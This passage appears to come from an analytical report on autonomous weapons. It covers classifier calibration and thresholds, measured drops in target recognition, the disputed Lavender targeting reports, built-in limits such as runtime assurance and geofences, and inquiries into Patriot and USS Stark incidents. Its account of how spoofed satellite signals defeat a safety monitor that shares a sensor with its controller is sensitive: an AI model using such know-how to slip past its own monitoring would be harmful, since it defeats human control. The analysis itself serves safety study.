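A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Among all the objects that a calibrated classifier labels "tank, 0.87", 87% are tanks. Raw scores from neural networks are often miscalibrated, so engineers run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, count how often each score was correct, and fit a function that converts raw scores into those frequencies. A commander can then compare the converted score with *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>), which is the decision rule's threshold written as a probability. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a miss, the weapon should attack only when the score is above 0.91.

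Calibration holds only for conditions like those in the labelled images. Suppose engineers calibrate the example classifier on images where one object in ten is a target. An object with a raw score of 3 then has an 86% chance of being a target, and the software displays "0.86". Over a road where one object in a hundred is a target, the software still displays "0.86" for an object with that score, but the chance that it is a target is 36%, or 4% if the weather also raises the scores of non-targets by 1.

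Users who know that the base rate has changed can correct for it fairly easily. The odds against a target have risen from 9:1 to 99:1, so users convert the displayed probability to odds in favor of a target and divide by 11. The change in the weather is much harder to correct for, because engineers need images from the new conditions with verified labels. During a battle, such labels are scarce and arrive late.

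Objects outside the classifier's categories also distort the score. A typical classifier divides a total score of 1 among its categories, so most of the total for an unlisted vehicle may go to whichever category it resembles. A high score then means only that the object resembles this category more than the others.

### How one setting changes another

The effect of one tunable parameter usually depends on the others. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 objects are targets. If engineers add a speed range that 90 of the targets and 810 of the other objects pass, one in ten of the objects that reach the classifier is a target, and a threshold of 2 gives 71% correct attacks instead of 18%. If they later widen the speed range to catch slower targets, the share falls back towards 18%, even with the same threshold. This calculation assumes that the classifier scores the 810 objects no higher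 than the non-targets that the speed range excludes. Vehicles that move like tanks may also look like tanks, in which case the speed range helps less.

Error rates also depend on how many times the weapon scores an object. A weapon might score each object in ten successive video frames and attack if any score exceeds 3. If the errors in different frames were independent, using ten frames instead of one would cut the miss rate from 84% to 18%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate tenfold and lower the share of correct attacks from 54% to 38%. Requiring high scores in several consecutive frames has the opposite effects. In practice, frames taken moments apart share the same light and angle, so their errors tend to repeat, and both rules change the error rates less than they would if the errors were independent.

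With the threshold at 3 instead of 2, the weapon must examine about three times as many objects to find the same number of targets. If a commander loosens the operating constraints to allow this, the wider search offsets some of the reduction in wrongful attacks, but the expected number for every 50 real targets attacked is still about 42 instead of 225.

Repeated tuning can also overfit a weapon to the conditions in which it is validated. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon that developers trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits the weapon more closely to Europe, and it may then perform worse in tropical or East Asian surroundings, even though the training data included them. Overfitting is a familiar problem throughout machine learning.

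### Measured drops in target recognition

Recent research describes a case similar to that of the Air Force algorithm that proved far less accurate than people had thought. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested neural networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can show the ground at night and through cloud. One network learned to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8% of further images from those scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

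Much of the trouble came from the background. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images showing only the vehicle, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. With only the background visible, the network correctly identified 75.6% of vehicles in the familiar scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. It had evidently learned which vehicles appeared on which ground. The same happens on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a benchmark for more than 25 years and on which networks score about 99%. After Shaya erased the centre of every image, including the vehicle, a network trained on the remaining frame of ground scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

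The angle from which the radar looks down affects accuracy almost as much as the scene does. Networks trained on a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

Shaya also tested a partial library, in which 30 of the 40 vehicle models had training images at the test angle and the other ten did not. With a 45-degree gap, the network correctly named 9.0% of the images of those ten models, down from 22.4% when no model had training images at that angle. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 models. It did fairly well on those 30, so a user could easily have trusted it. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiments recorded only the name the network chose, not its score,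 so they do not show whether a stricter threshold would have caught the errors.

The network had to choose among 40 civilian models, so these figures are not false alarm rates for a weapon. Confusing one lorry with another would not affect a munition that attacks only tanks. The result is still relevant to weapons because accuracy in the training conditions gave almost no indication of the drop. Shaya suggests a hand-written criterion as a safeguard. The radar's angle is always known, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library and refer the image to a human analyst if the gap is large.

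Military vehicles are similarly hard to detect with ordinary cameras. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors trained on civilian images. They used 3,316 video frames from France and Norway that included T-72s, other armoured vehicles, civilian cars and people. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%, although it only had to find people and vehicles, not tell tanks from cars. Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds, so a low value means that no threshold gives both few false alarms and few misses.

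Further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised that detector's score on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8%, but lowered its score on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%. Adjusting a threshold can involve a similar trade-off. Liezenga and colleagues had no detector trained on military footage for comparison, so the study does not measure how much performance fell. Some of the errors were harmless, such as tank outlines that left out the gun barrel. Even so, their conclusion that developers still need military training data seems sound.

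### Disputed reports about Lavender's threshold

Lavender, an Israeli military system, supplies information about people that analysts and officers use to choose targets. It is not an autonomous weapon, and aircraft or other forces carry out any attack later. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock places it earlier in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. It is still relevant here because former users say that officers changed its threshold during the war in Gaza. The army denies that the system works as these users describe.

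*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people it had marked and judged 90% of the identifications correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists with very little checking. A senior officer said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The officer put the peak number of potential targets at 37,000 but said it kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

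The IDF, Israel's military, replied that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In June 2024 it added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes," as quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

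Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Schmitt accepts the description of Lavender as a database but has no first-hand knowledge of its use. Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) describes a film with testimony from 24 anonymous insiders, some of it about using AI to identify suspected militants. Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent of the earlier report.

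Besides the testimony of anonymous sources, Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture is difficult to reconcile with the army's denial that it uses any such system. But the officer was talking about an operation in 2021, and the tool may not have been Lavender.

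If the officers' account is accurate, the 90% figure cannot justify strikes at a lower threshold. It applies only to the people the system marked at one setting, and each reduction adds people who resemble known militants less. Even at 90%, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people marked in error. In a population of 2.3 million, that is a false alarm rate of about 0.16%. If the rate rose to 0.5%, roughly 11,000 people would be marked in error. The error rate would also be difficult to monitor. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who took part in the interview with Woodcock, says that Lavender learns from a small number of confirmed militants and a large amount of unlabelled data. Such data include no confirmed civilians, so nobody could use them to count false alarms.

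Officers may also have changed the limit on civilian deaths at the same time. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed strikes on junior operatives that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald, the researcher Steven Feldstein said the army seemed to have become more willing to accept civilian casualties. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out strikes with excessive expected harm. The limit on civilian deaths is separate from the rating threshold, but their effects multiply, because a lower threshold puts more people on the list by mistake and a higher limit allows the strikes on them to kill more of their families and neighbours.

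## Limits built into the machine

A torpedo's warhead will not explode unless it has armed, even if the submarine's crew wants it to. Functional limits like this one are hard to loosen under pressure, but users may also be unable to lift a limit that turns out to be wrong.

### Arming distances, timers and cut-outs

The oldest functional limits depend on something simple, such as distance, time or direction, and do not require the weapon to recognise anything.

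An arming distance protects the people who fire the weapon. The common 40 mm grenade for rifle-mounted launchers arms about 14 to 27 metres from the muzzle, so it should not explode if it hits a wall right in front of the soldier who fired it.

But a weapon can travel a long way and still come back to its user. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo tended to run in circles, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the navy never completely solved the problem. No Mark 14 is known to have sunk its own submarine, but a newer Mark 18 sank the *Tang* in October 1944, and a circling torpedo of unknown type had sunk the *Tullibee* seven months earlier. The torpedo that hit the *Tang* had run far enough to arm before it came back.

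Later torpedoes therefore carry an anti-circular-run device, which compares the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch and shuts the weapon down if it has turned back too far. The drawback is that the device may also shut down a homing torpedo that is turning round to search again after a miss.

Timers limit how long a weapon stays dangerous. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate the rest so that at most one in 1,000 of those scattered still works after 120 days. Under these limits, up to 1,000 of 10,000 scattered mines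 could remain after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120.

The backup can be as simple as a battery that runs down. This is a good design because nothing has to work for the mine to become safe, whereas self-destruction needs a working timer and detonator. However, a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive, and a farmer who finds it cannot tell that the battery is dead.

Direction is the easiest of the three to limit. Ships' gun mounts have cut-outs that break the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the ship's own mast or deck. A cut-out covers only what the designers mapped, so it doesn't protect a friendly ship in the line of fire.

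### Attack caps, firing locks and frozen software

Designers can also cap the number of attacks with a counter that blocks the firing circuit at the limit until a human resets it. Suppose a reusable drone flies over a convoy of 12 civilian lorries on one mission in 20, and its classifier always mistakes that model of lorry for a military vehicle. Without a cap, the drone attacks all 12, which averages 0.6 wrongful attacks per mission. A cap of two attacks per mission reduces the average to 0.1 and the worst case to two lorries.

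A group of drones can exceed the cap set on each one. Twelve drones with a cap of one each could still destroy the whole convoy, unless they share a count over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Caps are also dangerous on defensive weapons, because a ship's gun that stops after ten engagements cannot shoot down an eleventh missile.

Another option is to make a weapon unable to fire without a person. The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can detect and track people. In 2015, an engineer at its manufacturer, DoDaam, told the BBC that the original version could fire automatically, but customers had asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. DoDaam made operators enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. Army Guide's catalogue entry, *Super aEgis II Robot*, still lists autonomous firing "with Safety", so the company seems to have locked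 the ability without removing it. Whoever controls the software can undo such a lock. A trigger circuit that carries current only while someone holds down a switch would be harder to reverse.

Designers can prevent a weapon from learning during a mission. Engineers freeze the numerical weights of its neural network before launch and store them where no onboard software can overwrite them. The weapon in the air is then the same as the one the testers examined, and an enemy cannot use decoys to change how it classifies objects. It can still record data for engineers to retrain it later, but it will repeat its mistakes until they do.

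Such a ban needs a precise definition of learning. Many seekers keep updating a stored image of the target, because the target grows and turns in the camera's view as the missile approaches. A ban on every change to stored data would prevent this, so designers have to specify which values may change in flight.

### Runtime assurance

The limits above each depend on one or two simple quantities. A drone that a neural network flies can get into trouble through a combination of speed, height and heading, none of which is dangerous alone. Engineers deal with this through runtime assurance, in which simple software supervises complex software while the machine operates. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. The basic one works as follows:

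1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command, such as "accelerate north".
2. A monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch gives control to the backup, which carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as braking.
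5. The primary controller gets control back once the danger has passed. In some designs, a human has to reset the system first.

The third step is necessary because a vehicle that has not yet broken a limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no driver could stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid a violation.

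This arrangement is attractive for machine learning because the monitor and the backup can be small enough to verify even when the primary controller is not. Engineers can also retrain the neural network without verifying the monitor again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The arrangement also adds parts that can fail and software that hackers can attack, so they advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

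### The barrier condition

Some designs adjust the command gradually instead of switching to a backup. They use a function *h*(*x*) that measures how much margin is left, where *x* is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The safe set consists of all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. In the form used by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), every command must satisfy

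ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

Here *u* is the command, ḣ(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and *α* is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, so the margin cannot shrink. Further inside, it can shrink, but no faster than *α* times its current value. Even at the fastest permitted rate, the margin after time *t* is *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which approaches zero without becoming negative. The software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller proposed.

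For example, suppose a drone flies straight towards a boundary at speed *v*. The boundary is a distance *d* away, and the drone can brake at up to *a*, so it needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The margin is the distance left over:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If *u* is the drone's acceleration, then ḣ = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the highest acceleration the software would allow a drone that is flying at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Negative numbers mean the drone must brake.

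| Distance to boundary | Margin *h* | Limit with *α* = 0.5 per second | Limit with *α* = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 60 m | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 120 m | 30 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 105 m | 15 m | −3.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 90 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With the smaller *α*, the drone slows down early and gently, while with the larger one it keeps its speed for longer and then brakes harder. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar range, from a permissive check to early intervention. So *α* is a tunable parameter inside a functional limit. Mathematically, neither value lets the drone cross the boundary, but a real drone that brakes late has less room for delays and measurement errors.

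### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how well runtime assurance can work. It addresses one known failure, in which an unconscious or disoriented pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 fatalities.

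Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the two intersect, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

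JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes an executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, as saying the anti-crash system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it has also saved three F-22s. The manufacturer benefits from a high count, but many of these saves are probably real, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. The count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) says the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past kinds of crash.

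The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. This order makes sense because the system protects pilots only if they leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off.

The engineers therefore had to find out when a pilot would consider a recovery premature. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated their anxiety and the timing. The engineers calculated how much time had been left before an aggressive recovery could no longer clear the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts within that window, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it should interrupt only pilots who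 are in trouble. At 400 knots an aircraft travels about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the prediction has to be very accurate.

Other requirements prevent activation during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can also choose a mode for flying very low, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of tests.

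Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, and the main reason the pilots gave for trusting Auto GCAS was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots may trust it too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them. A weapon's crew might similarly bypass a built-in limit that often blocked good shots, or take more risks with one that seemed infallible.

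### A geofence under jamming

A geofence is a boundary that software prevents a vehicle from crossing. It builds the area limit into the vehicle instead of relying on operators to follow a rule. How well it works depends on where the vehicle starts to brake.

A drone that flies at 30 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. It travels 30 m during the delay and 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m while braking. Designers have to add to the 120 m the largest error they expect in the drone's measured position. With an error of 5 m, the drone must begin its stop 125 m from the boundary. If jamming raises the error to 200 m, it must begin 320 m away.

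If designers fix the margin at 125 m and the error grows to 200 m, the drone could already be 75 m outside the boundary when it begins to stop. It would come to rest 195 m outside.

In an area 2 km on each side, a margin of 125 m leaves 77% of the ground where the drone can fly at full speed towards the boundary, but the 320 m margin needed to allow for jamming leaves only 46%. Halving the speed to 15 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 120 m to 37.5 m, but does not reduce the 200 m position error.

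Fixed-wing drones cannot stop in the air, so their usual backup is to circle. At 30 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 160 m. With the one-second delay, a drone heading straight for the boundary needs about 190 m of room, plus the position error.

Designers can avoid wasting so much ground by having the software estimate its position error and widen the margin only when the estimate rises. This works when the receiver loses its signal. But an enemy can transmit false satellite signals that look genuine, and the estimated error may then stay at 5 m while the actual error grows to 200 m.

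### When the monitor shares a sensor with the controller

If the monitor and the primary controller use the same satellite receiver, a false signal misleads both. The controller steers the drone out of the permitted area, and the monitor approves each command because the drone appears to be well inside it.

A shared sensor can make a second check much less effective. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in one mission in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through in one mission in 100,000. If a sensor fault also defeats both in one mission in 10,000, dangerous errors get through in 11 missions in 100,000, and better software in the controller or the monitor would hardly reduce that number.

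Aircraft already have such shared dependencies. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a December 2023 accident in South Korea in which the failure of a combined GPS and inertial navigation unit left the pilot without primary flight and navigation instruments in bad weather. A monitor that relied on the same unit would have lost its data too.

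The designers of Auto GCAS required it not to activate if a supporting subsystem had failed, so that a navigation failure would not cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Software can detect some failures by checking for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. These checks work better against broken sensors than against an enemy, who can supply false readings within that range. A separate sensor that works on a different principle offers more protection. Inertial navigation, for example, calculates position from measured accelerations and needs no radio signal, although its errors grow over time.

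### Hazards missing from the safe set

*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) calls a system safe with respect to a "user-defined" set if it never leaves that set. A proof of safety in this sense covers only the dangers somebody included in the definition, so a drone with a perfect geofence can still attack a bus inside the fence.

Engineers can add hazards to the definition as they discover them, but the new limits may conflict with the old ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the fence as a result. A single monitor for both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids them, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

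Sometimes no manoeuvre avoids both hitting the ground and crossing the geofence, so the designers have to decide in advance which limit the aircraft will break. If there is a pilot on board, it makes sense to put avoiding the ground first. For an armed drone next to a town, crashing in an empty field inside the geofence may be better than leaving it.

### When there is no safe fallback

Runtime assurance needs a safe backup action. A car can stop, a multicopter can hover and a fixed-wing drone can circle. A loitering munition also has fairly good options, since it can disarm itself and come down on empty ground.

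Even for movement, a safe command may not exist, because safety requirements can conflict with the limits of a vehicle's actuators. A drone moving too fast for its brakes would be one example. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict and, for systems that follow linear equations, derives tests that let engineers check in advance that a safe command will exist.

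Defensive weapons have a problem that these tests cannot solve. Suppose a ship's radar detects an object that could be a missile or a friendly jet. The software must not fire at friendly aircraft, and it must not let a missile reach the ship. If it cannot identify the object in time, either firing or holding fire could violate one of these requirements. Better identification or earlier detection would help, but stronger actuators would not. The designers must choose whether the system fires by default, which again depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with failing to stop a missile.

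People have died because a defence was disabled, so holding fire is not automatically the safe choice. A limit can also make a weapon less dependable, because a gun that fires only on a remote operator's command cannot fire when the remote system breaks down. StrategyPage (2020) reports that after an accidental shooting by North Korean troops, South Korean attempts to use a remotely controlled machine gun failed because of a "system problem".

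### Terrain and civilians

The rule "do not hit the ground" is unusually easy to write as a safe set. The margin *h* can be the smallest height above the terrain along the predicted recovery path. Engineers can calculate *h* from a map and the aircraft's position and speed. It changes smoothly as the aircraft descends, so the software can act before it reaches zero. Mountains are also fixed in place and not camouflaged.

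No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, because under the law of armed conflict that status depends on facts such as whether the person belongs to an armed force. Civilians can also lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, even if they look the same as before.

Engineers could instead define *h* using *P*, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person is a civilian. If *h* = 0.01 − *P*, for example, the weapon may attack only when *P* is at most 1%. But the monitor would then need a classifier about as complex as the one it supervises, and just as hard to verify. The weapon could also satisfy the limit and still attack a farmer with a shovel, if the classifier estimated *P* at 0.5%. *P* can jump between two video frames when the farmer turns round, so it may cross the limit too suddenly for the software to act. And the software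 couldn't correct a mistake after the warhead exploded, whereas Auto GCAS can correct a dive until the last second or two.

Designers can still protect some civilians by limiting what a machine can measure. They could program a weapon not to arm within 300 metres of any school on its map, with *h* equal to the distance from the nearest school minus 300 metres. This is as easy to write as a limit on height above terrain, and it protects the school as long as the map and the measured position are right. It does not protect the school's children after their families have fled to a barn elsewhere, because the limit applies only around mapped schools.

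## Accidents that involved a known fault or a safety setting

Most of the public evidence about how these measures work in war comes from air defences. Ships and missile batteries have had automatic firing modes for about 40 years, and some of their accidents led to formal inquiries. In some, a weapon fired at a friendly aircraft, and in others a defence that might have stopped a missile never fired. In several cases a human gave the order to fire, but these cases are still relevant because the people in charge relied on the same classifications and identification signals that an automatic mode uses.

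### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement let the battery's operators fire in self-defence because such a missile could have been heading for its radar.

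The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they had to fit many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

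The IFF check failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found its encrypted mode, Mode 4, working before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them could have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 still worked.

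The board says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning it was largely cut off from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

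IFF was known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many training exercises. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

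Because there were so few missiles, a missing IFF reply isn't enough to identify one. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer 1% of the time. Missiles never answer, so a missing reply is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, but this only raises the odds that an object is a missile from 1:4,000 to 1:40. The rest of the evidence has to come from the object's flight profile, and matching broad criteria adds little. The starting odds were probably even lower for anti-radiation missiles, since neither report mentions Iraq firing any.

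According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Central Command investigation also concluded that a transponder failure had led to the misidentification, and found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed about the transponder but listed seven other contributory factors, including those procedures and rules. The British finding seems more useful because some transponder failures are inevitable.

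### An order to get ready

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had written in a last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of the top concerns of flying there.

The Army had already taken a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains it from the perspective of an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the first accident, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley gives this account of what happened next:

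1. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot.
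4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected position of the missile, and found the F/A-18.

The standby setting only delayed firing and did not address false tracks or misidentification. The order that ended the delay was, in effect, an order to fire. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have separated preparing to fire from firing, but Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for that much human involvement, so commanders had no good setting to choose.

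Central Command explained the false track differently. It found that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that the air-defence headquarters had then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary does not explain why the jet was misidentified. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic technical problems had contributed, and another report in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs as saying that operators saw "spurious targets" on their screens. This fits Hawley's account, but interference remains a suggested cause. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often not enough data to establish exactly what had failed.

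After the second loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left almost no time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more of them, so the units never had to stop one under this restriction.

The longer-term changes addressed the causes more directly. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors and giving operators more control. The Army changed its procedures for approving engagements and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

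The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets. The Army originally advised against using this mode on the Patriot, but commanders came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, despite reports of near misses. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers. An Army investigator later said that Hawley had predicted in that paper everything that went wrong in Iraq.

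### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many redactions, found that the *Stark* never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

The crew detected the aircraft on radar at about 8:58 pm. At 9:03, a sailor asked to send the pilot a standard warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons said to wait. The Mirage turned towards the ship at 9:05, but nobody noticed for two minutes. It launched its first missile at 9:07, and the missile struck at 9:09.

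The *Stark* had a Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain told reporters that the crew normally kept it in a manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The fear was reasonable. In 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoys from the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri* instead. In 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target.

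But the Navy's investigation found that the *Stark*'s Phalanx was on stand-by, a step below manual, throughout the attack. The risk to friendly aircraft explains why the gun was not in automatic, but not why nobody had it ready to fire under an operator's control. The operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes before the missiles hit, and the weapons control officer's position was empty until the last minutes.

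The Phalanx also had a known fault, an improperly connected wire that made it fail one of its tests intermittently. The captain knew about it but did not report it, because the gun was thought to be usable and a replacement part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun for eight weeks. The investigation's timeline makes it more likely that the gun did not fire because nobody switched it out of stand-by, though an early Los Angeles Times article, *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, raised the possibility that the fault was the cause.

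The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says that false alarms had also led the operator of the ship's radar-warning equipment to turn off the sound that announced incoming missiles. It is unclear whether the equipment detected the Exocets, but if it did, the operator would have had to notice a symbol on a screen.

The destroyer *Coontz* had handled a similar situation differently three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew radioed for identification, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile and armed the decoy launcher. These steps reduced the danger from a missile without letting any weapon fire by itself. The aircraft never turned towards the ship.

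The Navy changed its rules of engagement in the Gulf after the attack, although investigators had found that the old rules were sufficient for the ship to defend itself. They mostly blamed the captain's leadership and the readiness of the officers and sailors on watch.

### INS Hanit

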